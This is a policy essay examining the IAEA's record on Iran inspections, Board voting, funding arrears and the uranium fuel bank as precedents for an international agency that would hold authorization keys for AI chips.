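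The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Agency stopped all its remaining work in the country. Two days later the IAEA (2026) had no indication that anyone had hit a nuclear installation, but it could not reach Iran's regulator to ask. Later strikes did hit nuclear sites. The war still had no settlement in November, when Trump said he did not need a deal to end it.

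### What inspectors lost

Inspectors have lost access to Iran in stages, and the bombing of 2025 only speeded up a decline that began four years earlier.

| Period | What inspectors could do in Iran |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Visit declared sites, plus the wider access of the Additional Protocol |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Visit declared sites under the safeguards agreement |
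| January 2016 to February 2021 | All of the above, plus the 2015 deal's checks on mills and centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Visit declared sites, almost daily, with a shrinking view of everything else |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | Visit most undamaged sites |
| Since June 2026 | Visit the Bushehr power station |

The most serious loss concerns the uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kg each. The material would need very little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent usual for weapons, because about 99 percent of the work, on the standard measure of enrichment effort, is already done. To collect 60 atoms of uranium-235, a plant has to start with about 8,400 atoms of natural uranium. It must remove about 8,300 atoms of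 uranium-238 to reach 60 percent, and then only 33 more to reach 90 percent.

The whole stock would fit in a few dozen steel cylinders on a truck. The Agency normally verifies such material every month, as the Russian outlet The Insider noted, and by mid-November 2026 it had missed 17 months of checks. Grossi told the Board in June that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites. The Agency also cannot account for about 8,600 kg of low enriched uranium, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

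The Agency is now left with informed guesses. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* says the Agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* recalls that in June Grossi called it the "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved. Neither statement is a measurement, and an inspectorate that built its reputation on measuring should probably make such statements sparingly.

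The Agency also "does not know" the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the November report quoted in Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel network that the 2025 campaign targeted.

Some routine contact continues, including on spent power-reactor fuel, which was never the main worry. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran's atomic energy organisation was helping to arrange equipment for checking Bushehr's spent fuel before it goes into a new store (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

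### Fourteen votes

The Board adopted every resolution on Iran without a vote until August 2005, and it closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work by consensus in December 2015. The other fourteen resolutions went to a vote.

| Date | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
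| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 27 November 2009 | Called for a halt to building at Fordow | 25 | 3 | 6 | Cuba, Malaysia, Venezuela |
| 18 November 2011 | Expressed concern over weapons research | 32 | 2 | 1 | Cuba, Ecuador |
| 13 September 2012 | Pressed for answers on that research | 31 | 1 | 3 | Cuba |
| 19 June 2020 | Called for access to two undeclared sites | 25 | 2 | 7 | China, Russia |
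| 8 June 2022 | Called for answers on uranium traces | 30 | 2 | 3 | China, Russia |
| 17 November 2022 | Called those answers essential and urgent | 26 | 2 | 5 | China, Russia |
| 5 June 2024 | Repeated the demand | 20 | 2 | 12 | China, Russia |
| 21 November 2024 | Asked for a comprehensive report | 19 | 3 | 12 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
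| 20 November 2025 | Demanded an account of the uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated that demand | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

Russia and China abstained in 2005 and then voted with the West four times in a row. Since June 2020 they have opposed all nine resolutions. The American withdrawal from the 2015 deal fits the timing of this shift better than the war in Ukraine does, because their opposition began twenty months before Russia's full invasion. Both governments hold Washington responsible for the deal's collapse.

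Abstentions averaged five or six in the first five votes and almost nine in the later nine. They jumped to 12 in 2024, stayed at about that level through 2025, and then fell. The same 35 states sat on the Board for the last three votes, so changes of membership cannot explain why the number voting against Iran rose from 19 to 21 to 23. The first of those three votes came just after the bombing of 2025, and the last came ten months later. Iran's continued refusal to account for its uranium seems to have lost it more sympathy than the second war gained it.

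Both findings of non-compliance passed with fewer than 24 votes, so a rule requiring two-thirds of all members would have blocked them. It would also have blocked the report of September 2026, which was one vote short of that threshold. Of the steps in the Iran case that carried legal weight, only the report of 2006 would have passed. Drafters might consider such a rule if they want a chip agency to act only on broad agreement.

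### From first evidence to finding

| | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | August 2002 (Natanz) | September 2018 (Turquzabad) |
| Agency first reports its own evidence | June 2003 | November 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| Accusation to finding | 37 months | 80 months |
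| Agency's evidence to finding | 27 months | 67 months |
| Finding to report | 4 months | 15 months |

The inspectors caused a small part of the delay. In each case they needed 10 to 14 months to find their own evidence for an accusation. The Board then took more than two years to make a finding in the first case and more than five in the second. It delayed deliberately because governments were using the threat of a finding in negotiations and would lose that leverage once the Board made one. Both times, the Board also made the finding in one resolution and left the report that the Statute requires to another.

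The growth of Iran's uranium stockpile during the delay matters more than the delay itself. In November 2019 Iran had a few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it above 5 percent. By the Board's second finding, Iran had enough 60 percent material for ten bombs. This stockpile did not violate Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets no limit on enrichment. It was what frightened governments, but the legal case rested on traces from work that had ended some twenty years earlier. A chip-key treaty could go wrong in the same way if it defined violations to include missing paperwork and hidden hardware but not the capability of an AI system that someone was training openly.

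### The Security Council after September 2026

Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the Agency, said on behalf of the four Western sponsors that the report of 9 September 2026 was needed to show "that safeguards obligations are not optional". Few people expected the Council to act. Eight days after the report, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution that would have kept a panel of experts working on the sanctions against Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that vetoes have also blocked resolutions on ending the war.

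On 27 October the Council discussed Iran. Russia and China voted against the agenda, but the veto does not apply to procedural questions, and the agenda passed by 11 votes to two. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, Russia's ambassador argued that the Council's business with Iran had ended in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal expired. The Council took no decision on Iran's uranium.

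On 13 November the Agency reported that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, which is a weaker claim than that Iran had diverted some. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), citing the same document, reports that Iran had told the Agency in writing that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Six days after the Agency's report, the four Western powers accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Kommersant reported that by 23 November a senior member of Iran's parliament was offering to pass a law leaving the non-proliferation treaty as soon as the leadership asked for one. If Iran left, its comprehensive agreement would lapse, and the Agency would lose its present right to ask about the 440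 kg.

### The charge of politicization

Iran, Russia and China say Western governments use the Agency as a weapon. Iran's mission in Vienna calls the Board's findings "ultra vires" (beyond its legal powers) and says the Board cannot address the causes of the crisis because "it embraces the aggressor as a member" (Tabnak, *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*). In a joint statement that month, the three governments said inspections could resume fully only after the attacks ended and there were credible assurances against new ones, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* by Al-Manar, the television station of Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally.

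Parts of the charge are weak. Najafi argued that the Board had settled all past issues in 2015, so nobody could reopen them. But inspectors found the uranium in 2019 and 2020, so the Board could not have settled questions about it in 2015. He also said that nobody had ever attacked safeguarded facilities containing nuclear material in this way. The scale was new, but American aircraft had bombed Iraq's safeguarded reactors at Tuwaitha in January 1991.

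The argument that inspection has become physically impossible is stronger, but it applies only to some of the sites. A collapsed tunnel that may be contaminated is hard to enter. However, Grossi told the Council in October that Iran was also withholding access to undamaged facilities other than Bushehr. Iran had let inspectors into most of these a year earlier.

Iran's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under safeguards. The Board condemned the attack five days later, and the Security Council did so unanimously the following week. In 2025 the Board met in emergency session but did not condemn anyone. That September, at the General Conference, Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites after American diplomats warned that it could cost the Agency money, according to press reports. Grossi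 has repeatedly said that nobody should attack a nuclear facility, but his statements don't have the force of a decision by the Board, where the United States has a permanent place and a vote.

A second difficulty is that Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to tell the Agency where its uranium is, and during a war that declaration is also a list of targets. The Director General's confidential reports usually leak. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which is why Iran asked the Agency to guard its confidentiality. Iran may be using this fear as a pretext, but an innocent government could reasonably share it. An agency that kept a register of the world's large data centres would hold the same kind of list, and a government at war would hesitate to keep its entry up to date.

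### Whether the June 2025 resolution was cover for the attack

In June 2026, Araghchi wrote to Board members that attacks had begun less than 24 hours after the previous year's resolution, and asked whether the Agency was again providing political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. His timing was right for Israel, which began bombing the morning after the resolution, but not for the United States, which joined nine days later.

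The vote almost certainly did not cause the attack. Prime Minister Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally set the date for the end of April. The United States was already moving embassy staff out of Iraq the day before the vote, and an air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare. The second war does not fit Araghchi's pattern well either, because the Board's latest resolution was by then a hundred days old.

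A resolution can still be useful to an attacker without causing the attack. Netanyahu justified the bombing by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, which matched the Agency's figures at the time, and the recent finding of non-compliance made it easier for friendly governments to excuse him. The United States sponsored the resolution when it had good reason to expect the attack, since Trump said afterwards that he had known of Israel's plans. Whether the British, French and German sponsors knew is not public. The finding did not authorize force, and the later resolutions that the Arms Control Association and A News describe supported a diplomatic solution.

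Even so, the Board would have been wrong to drop an accurate finding because somebody might misuse it. If it had, any government could have suppressed a finding by threatening to bomb the state concerned. The Board could have reduced the risk of misuse by acting in 2021 or 2022, when the evidence was much the same and no attack was near.

### The reports, the votes and the enforcement

The Secretariat's reports on Iran have been accurate about what inspectors measured. Agency staff confirmed Iran's account that the uranium particles came from Pakistan when a harsher finding would have suited Washington, and they certified Iran's compliance with the 2015 deal after Trump had denounced it. In May 2025 they stated that Iran had no organised weapons programme under way, as American intelligence had told Congress two months earlier. Their worst statement was ElBaradei's report in November 2003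 of "no evidence" that Iran's hidden work was connected with weapons. It described the Agency's file correctly but gave a misleading picture of Iran. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, called it impossible to believe, and the Agency's 2015 assessment supported him by finding that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003.

The IAEA did much worse at detection. An exile group exposed Natanz, Western intelligence exposed Fordow, and an Israeli tip led to Turquzabad. Nobody has checked the agency's findings from 2019 to 2025 the way the Iraq Survey Group checked its 2003 findings on Iraq, and the bombing has destroyed some of the evidence a future survey would need.

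The Board's record is worse. Good evidence supported both of its findings, but both came years late, when they suited the diplomacy of the states sponsoring them. The Board was too patient while Iran's uranium stock grew, and it was silent when two governments bombed sites under its own inspectors' seals. These failings did not make either finding false, but they gave Iran, Russia and China a case that undecided governments could take seriously, as the abstentions of 2024 and 2025 suggest.

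The Agency did not control enforcement, and the results were uneven. The sanctions of 2006 to 2015 helped produce a deal that worked while all its parties kept to it, but the United States was the first to abandon it. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the declared enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The bombing also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Whether Iran is now further from a bomb depends on who controls the 440 kg of uranium, and the inspectors who could have established that are no longer in Iran.

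Snapback, the closest thing in this history to Buterin's weekly signature, worked as its drafters intended. Any single party could start the process, after which sanctions relief lapsed by default and no veto could stop it. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared the result void, and sanctions are only partly in force when two great powers ignore them. AI chips would stop without a signature whether or not Russia and China accepted the reason. But a government convinced that the stop was unlawful would have the strongest motive to open up its chips and remove the lock.

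## Who pays, and what happens when they do not

A government that resents an international agency can pay its dues late instead of defying it. The IAEA's two largest payers, the United States and China, now both habitually pay late. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. An agency holding chip authorization keys would also depend on governments to pay for its staff and inspections.

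### Where the money comes from

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Nuclear verification, which includes all safeguards work, accounts for €171.4 million, or 39 percent. Almost all the money comes from assessed contributions, the dues that the General Conference sets for each member. Interest, fees and other income bring in less than €7 million. Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the operating budget, while travel and equipment together make up about 8 percent, so the IAEA can cut little without reducing staff.

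The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains how it divides the bill. It starts from the rates that members pay at the United Nations, which depend mainly on national income. The largest payer is charged 22 percent at the UN but 25 percent at the IAEA. The 21 poorest members pay 0.001 percent each at both. The remaining members pay 77.944 percent at the UN and have to cover only 74.979 percent at the IAEA, so the Agency multiplies each of their UN rates by

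74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.962

*Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists the rates of FAO's largest payers, which are almost the same as their UN rates. Multiplying the rates by this coefficient gives approximate IAEA dues for 2026.

| Country | Share of IAEA dues | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | €110 million |
| China | 19.2% | €84 million |
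| Japan | 6.7% | €29 million |
| Germany | 5.5% | €24 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | €17 million |
| France | 3.7% | €16 million |

Six countries owe nearly two-thirds of the total. The United States and 31 other members pay slightly more than the table shows, because they cover the discounts that poorer members get on safeguards costs. The Agency has been phasing out those discounts since 2006.

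In The Korea Times, Tilemann and Carlson put the combined American and Chinese share at "45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget — roughly $250 million". The percentage matches the scale. The dollar figure is presumably what the two countries owe together, since the whole budget is far larger, but it still looks high because the scale implies a little under €200 million.

The Agency also depends on extrabudgetary contributions, which governments give voluntarily for purposes they choose. The 2026 programme lists €187.6 million of planned work as "unfunded", meaning that the Secretariat must look for donors. That is a quarter of the €759 million the Agency hopes to spend in total, including technical help for developing countries. Unfunded work makes up €51 million of the €224 million for verification and about 85 percent of the total for nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear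 material from thieves and terrorists.

IAEA members set the regular budget together, but each government decides alone what its voluntary contributions will pay for. Tilemann and Carlson describe governments that insisted on small regular budgets and then offered extra money for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor of this kind, and China has become a significant one. If an agency holding AI chip keys relied on such contributions, many governments might fund inspections of their rivals' data centres, but few might fund inspections of their own.

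### Zero growth

The regular budget is small partly because the largest payers wanted it small. Since the 1960s the main Western contributors have coordinated their positions on the budgets of international organisations through the Geneva Group. According to Tilemann and Carlson, the group began pressing in the 1980s for zero real growth across the UN system, which lets a budget rise only as fast as prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which allows no increase even when prices rise.

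The Secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, with a price adjustment of 3.8 percent a year, but members agreed on zero nominal growth. The adjustment would have raised the budget to about €459 million in 2026 and €476 million in 2027. The budget will instead stay at €442 million, so the Agency loses €51 million over the two years. The Secretariat's 3.8 percent is somewhat generous, because only 2 percentage points of it were forecast inflation and the other 1.8 were a "correction factor". Inflation alone would put the loss at about €27 million.

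Against that, the Agency found €4.4 million in savings. But its workload is growing. It has gained twenty new members in ten years and has a record amount of material under safeguards. The EU (2026) told the Board's budget committee in May that repeated budgets of this kind "will not be sustainable over time", but agreed to support another one for the sake of consensus.

The policy has had exceptions. In 2003 the Board approved an above-inflation increase, most of it for safeguards, and in 2023 members revised the budget upwards to offset part of that period's high inflation. Even so, a chip-key treaty should not leave the budget to yearly consensus, because the number of AI data centres to inspect could grow much faster than the number of reactors.

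### The cash crisis of 2025-26

Even with an approved budget, the IAEA needs its members' dues to arrive before it can pay salaries. Members must pay within 30 days of the Agency's request or by the first day of the year, whichever is later, but many pay months afterwards. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid international bodies late in the calendar year, from the budget for its fiscal year beginning in October, so these bodies tend to run short of cash in summer.

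The IAEA had already come close to running out of money in September 2023, when members owed it more than €200 million and 44 percent of them were in arrears. Grossi told the Board that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights". According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, he named only one precedent, in 1995. He also thanked the American ambassador for letting the Agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month. In 2024 members paid, and the Agency had enough cash all year.

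The next crisis began in 2025. On 21 November, the day after the Board's resolution demanding an account of Iran's uranium, the EU (2025) responded to Grossi's warning of a "serious liquidity situation". It said that all EU members had paid in full and asked the other states to do the same. In May 2026 the EU (2026) reported that €124.2 million was outstanding in the 2025 accounts and called the increase unprecedented. The 2023 figure was higher, but Grossi gave it in September, when late payers still had months to settle. The 2025 debt is slightly more than the United States owes each year, although the EU did not name the debtors.

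In June Grossi told the Board that the money would run out in mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had still not paid for 2026, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The Agency made some of its savings by reducing staff benefits. It also moved to limit the cost of health insurance for its retired employees, to whom it owes about €409 million in future cover. It has set aside no money for this.

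The Agency did not shut down in mid-August. Inspectors were still working in the autumn, and the Agency issued its report on Iran in November. Some money must have arrived or some bills must have been deferred, but it is not publicly known whose payments kept the Agency open. In September Tilemann and Carlson still described an ongoing crisis and called the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour". In October an American policy brief, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026), pointed out that the State Department itself had identified the two agencies concerned as advancing American security.

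### How debtors lose their vote

Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute takes away a member's vote once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two years. The limit depends on the size of the debt, not its age, so a member that pays nothing reaches it after two years, one that pays half its dues every year after four, and one that pays nine-tenths after twenty. The United States could owe almost €220 million indefinitely without losing its vote.

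The United States recently managed a debt in this way at the UN, whose Charter has a similar rule. It is assessed 22 percent of a UN budget of $3.45 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). That is about $760 million a year, or roughly $1.5 billion over two years. In September 2026 the American debt to the regular budget stood at about $2.0 billion. Washington then paid $725 million, about a third of the debt, which left $1.312 billion owing (The Straits Times, *US pays $725 million to UN*). The remaining debt was less than two years of dues, and the UN announced that the American vote was safe for 2027.

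Tilemann and Carlson say the risk of losing their vote has so far deterred members from prolonged default at the IAEA. Despite the same risk at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the United States stopped paying in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine, and lost its vote there two years later.

One member of the IAEA's Board apparently missed the vote of 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council because of its debts. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives a count that includes only 34 of the 35 members. 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Associated Press, says one country, which it does not name, did not take part because it had not met its financial obligations. Venezuela would fit, since it was on the Board until later that month and had already lost its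 vote in the UN General Assembly over unpaid dues. The counts for the two previous votes on Iran, by the same 35 members, also add up to only 34, which is consistent with one debtor having been unable to vote for a year.

The missing vote did not change the outcome. But if the Board had needed the votes of two-thirds of all its members, one country's unpaid bill could have decided whether the Board sent Iran's case to the Security Council.

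The Statute lets the General Conference restore an indebted member's vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control. A key holder would need the same provision, because a government that controls access to the dollar can push a rival into arrears and make it lose its vote. Iran lost its UN vote in 2021 and again in 2022, when American sanctions were making it hard for Iran to transfer the money it owed.

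### Money and findings

No known safeguards finding has changed because a government paid late, but American pressure over money has worked at the General Conference. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld its contribution. It returned in early 1983, after Blix confirmed that Israel remained a full member. In 2025 Iran withdrew its draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites after American diplomats warned about funding. Both disputes were over joint declarations by governments, and neither required an inspector to change a measurement.

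The best evidence that the Secretariat's findings are safe from pressure by its funders comes from 2003. ElBaradei contradicted the United States over Iraq in March, and that summer Washington supported the increase in the safeguards budget. It later tried to remove ElBaradei, but it did not cut off the Agency's funding.

The events of 2026 are weaker evidence than they look. At the Board session where the June cash warning was discussed, Grossi also delivered a critical report on Iran and called attacks on nuclear facilities "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA (2026)). But he did not name the attackers in that remark, and the United States had no reason to punish the Agency for critical reports on Iran because it wanted them. China is a better test, because it was also paying late and had voted against every recent resolution on Iran. The reports did not shift toward China's position, but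 nobody knows whether its late payment had anything to do with Iran.

If an unpaid bill led an agency to soften an adjective or leave a question out of a report, the influence would be almost impossible to trace. Agency heads know who their creditors and debtors are. In August 2026 Grossi, then campaigning for the UN post, said of American withholding from the UN that he did not "find it illogical", though he added that dues are an obligation (TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*). Washington had meanwhile made its payments to the UN conditional on reform. A government willing to set such conditions could set others for a key holder, and because signing is a single act, a funder can easily ask for it.

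### Three signers with the same main funder

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects for the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the IAEA does for the non-proliferation treaty. It has its own treaty, board and budget, and would be a natural candidate for a second signer. In November 2026 it was missing about a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). A biological and chemical weapons expert told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

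The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that its head, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every division to pause operational activities from that date. The timing was bad because inspectors and the new Syrian government had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and were preparing to destroy them. Germany sent €1.4 million in emergency money and Spain sent €350,000, but both gifts went to trust funds for particular purposes, including the Syrian mission, and could not cover ordinary running costs, according to an Egyptian report, Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

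Other bodies were short of money at the same time. On 1 July the UN's controller said its cash would last only to the end of August (The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026)). By 31 August the United States had paid the FAO nothing for 2026 and still owed it dues from earlier years. Four organisations with separate treaties and governing bodies had the same problem within one year because they had the same largest contributor.

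The earlier arithmetic for three signers assumed that they fail independently, but signers that share a funder do not. Suppose, for illustration, that a main funder has a 5 percent chance each year of defaulting badly enough to close the body it pays for. If the three signers had different main funders, at least one would close in about 14 percent of years, and at least two in 0.7 percent. If they shared one, all three would close together in 5 percent of years. Under Buterin's rule that all three must sign, a shared funder would therefore make a financial stop less frequent. But it would also defeat the usual safeguard against accidents, which is to require only two signatures. That safeguard reduces the risk of a stop from 14 percent to 0.7 percent with separate funders, but leaves it at 5 percent with a shared one.

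A key holder short of money would probably cut inspections and analysis and go on signing rather than close. Producing a signature requires a few people and a well-guarded machine, while deciding whether to issue it requires inspectors, analysts, laboratories and travel, which are the operations the OPCW paused. If the largest payer also owned most of the world's AI chips, it would have a strong interest in keeping the signatures coming without the inspections, since it would lose more than anyone else if the signatures stopped. It could pay enough for the signatures but too little for anyone to check its laboratories. Late payment would then be more likely to let signatures continue when they should have stopped than to stop them wrongly.

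### Reserves, endowments and levies

The IAEA's Working Capital Fund pays the agency's bills until dues arrive. It has long stood at about €15 million, which covers less than two weeks' spending. In 2026 the Secretariat proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports the increase and expects to discuss the details in 2027. The larger fund would still be a smaller share of the budget than the OPCW's reserve, which was nearly a tenth of that agency's annual budget and had just run out.

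The table below shows how long a body with the IAEA's scale of dues could operate in a year when its largest payers sent nothing. It assumes that every other member paid in full on 1 January and that spending was spread evenly over the year.

| Who does not pay | No reserve | Reserve of one-twelfth of the budget | Reserve of one-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 weeks | 43 weeks | 52 weeks |
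| United States and China | 29 weeks | 33 weeks | 42 weeks |

The reserve would have to equal half a year's budget to outlast an American default of two years, the point at which a debtor loses its vote. But a reserve that size would let a debtor withhold money without causing an emergency that other governments would blame on it, and the members who pay on time would have paid for most of the reserve. A cheaper measure is to let the body keep what it doesn't spend. The UN had to return unspent money to its members, even when some of them had never paid, until the General Assembly changed the rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial.

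An endowment would free a key holder from depending on yearly dues. Nobody knows what a key holder would cost, but the OPCW's €83 million a year is a reasonable guess for a small inspectorate. Paying that forever would take an endowment of about €2.8 billion, or €8.3 billion for three signers, if it earned 3 percent above inflation. Its managers should not hold shares in AI or chip companies, because those shares would collapse in a pause and give the key holder a financial reason to sign. The money would also have to be held in some country's banking system, where a government could freeze it.

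A levy on AI chips would tie the agency's income to the number of machines under control. A levy of 0.25 percent would bring in €250 million for every €100 billion of chips sold, enough for all three signers at the same guessed cost. Companies could pay it directly, so no parliament would have to vote the money each year. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in Geneva, already gets more than nine-tenths of its income from fees for services such as international patent applications. The IAEA's charges of this kind are tiny, with €1.5 million in 2026 recovered from governments under safeguards agreements.

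The serious fault of a levy is that the key holder would lose income by refusing to sign, because a pause would cut chip sales. During a pause of one or two years, it would have less income just when it needed the most inspectors. The treaty could require it to save two years' spending from the levy before it took over the key. The key holder should also pay staff on a fixed scale and send any surplus elsewhere, so that nobody there gained from higher sales.

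Governments may object that control of the budget is one of their few checks on an agency able to stop the world's AI hardware. An endowment that lasted only fifteen years would partly answer that objection, because governments would then have to decide together whether to renew it. Until then, no single government could cut off the money. Under the same assumptions, the endowment would cost each signer about €1 billion.

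## The uranium fuel bank: the IAEA as custodian

The IAEA runs its uranium fuel bank entirely on donations that it collected in advance. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. The Agency owns this uranium and can sell it to a member state whose nuclear power stations have lost their normal supply. The Director General decides whether to sell. Elsewhere the Agency counts and seals material that belongs to others, so the fuel bank is its closest precedent for holding authorization keys.

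### Custody powers in the Statute

The first plans for international control of the atom were much bolder. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch urged governments to hand ownership of civil nuclear materials to an international authority, according to a study in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011). The 1953 proposal that led to the IAEA was more modest. Governments would give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an agency, which would store it and allocate it to peaceful uses, according to the IAEA's chronology.

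The Statute kept this idea. Article IX lets members make material available to the Agency, and they must then deliver it without delay to whichever member the Agency names. The Agency must guard anything it stores against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and must not let large amounts build up in one country or region. Under Article XII.A.5, the Agency can require a state to deposit any plutonium or other fissile material recovered from used fuel that exceeds the state's needs for research and specified reactors. The Agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for those uses.

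The Agency has hardly used these powers. In 1954, before the Statute existed, the United States changed its law so that it could supply friendly countries directly, and other exporters also preferred to deal with their customers themselves. Direct supply let suppliers set their own conditions and gave buyers little reason to go through the Agency, which arranged only some small supplies, mostly for research reactors. The deposit power is also limited to the Agency's own projects and arrangements whose parties ask for safeguards, and the 1971 model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements left it out.

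### The plutonium storage talks

By the mid-1970s more countries were planning to separate plutonium. Safeguards required them to account for it but did not limit how much they could accumulate. A Secretariat working group set up in June 1976 examined whether the Agency should start using its deposit power. According to the 1977 IAEA article *International Plutonium Management*, the tentative answer was that the time might be right. The system would have to treat all countries alike and control the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as export. The cost of a store did not look prohibitive.

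The Director General convened a group of experts on international plutonium storage in December 1978. According to *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983), the experts spent three years on a single scheme. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, and three other countries responded with one more restrictive than the original. The experts sent all three schemes to the Board without recommending any. In *International Plutonium Storage* (1983), the American official Turrentine was still asking how to keep the concept alive, but no such store ever opened.

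The Statute's wording helps explain why agreement was hard. If the Agency must return plutonium whenever the owner names a peaceful use, storing it there adds little more than delay and paperwork. But an international official could hold up a country's reactor programme if the Agency may judge whether the owner needs the plutonium. Owners had paid for their plutonium and had little to gain from giving the Agency that power. Britain alone now has roughly 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium in its own stores, or about 17,500 significant quantities.

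### A private pledge and two votes

ElBaradei revived the idea of international fuel arrangements in October 2003, while the Agency was investigating Iran's enrichment work. He hoped that countries with an assured fuel supply would not build their own enrichment plants. Governments, companies and one private organisation put forward twelve proposals for such arrangements in 2006 and 2007.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a stock of uranium that the IAEA would own, on condition that within two years member states added $100 million or the equivalent in uranium and the Agency approved the project. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge, in March 2009, met the $100 million target. Approval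 took longer, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative extended its deadline three times.

Many developing countries suspected that the exporters wanted a cartel, and that the scheme would erode their right under the non-proliferation treaty to develop nuclear technology. They had some grounds, because two of the earlier proposals, one from the United States and one from a group of six enrichment suppliers, restricted the recipients' own enrichment. The Board voted first on a Russian offer to keep a reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, which Russia would own and release on the Agency's instruction. It approved the offer in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions.

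On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the Agency's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the United States lobbied heavily and that the Board's membership had become more favourable. His country-by-country table shows that none of the eight states that had voted against Angarsk voted for the bank. Three had left the Board, four (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela) abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

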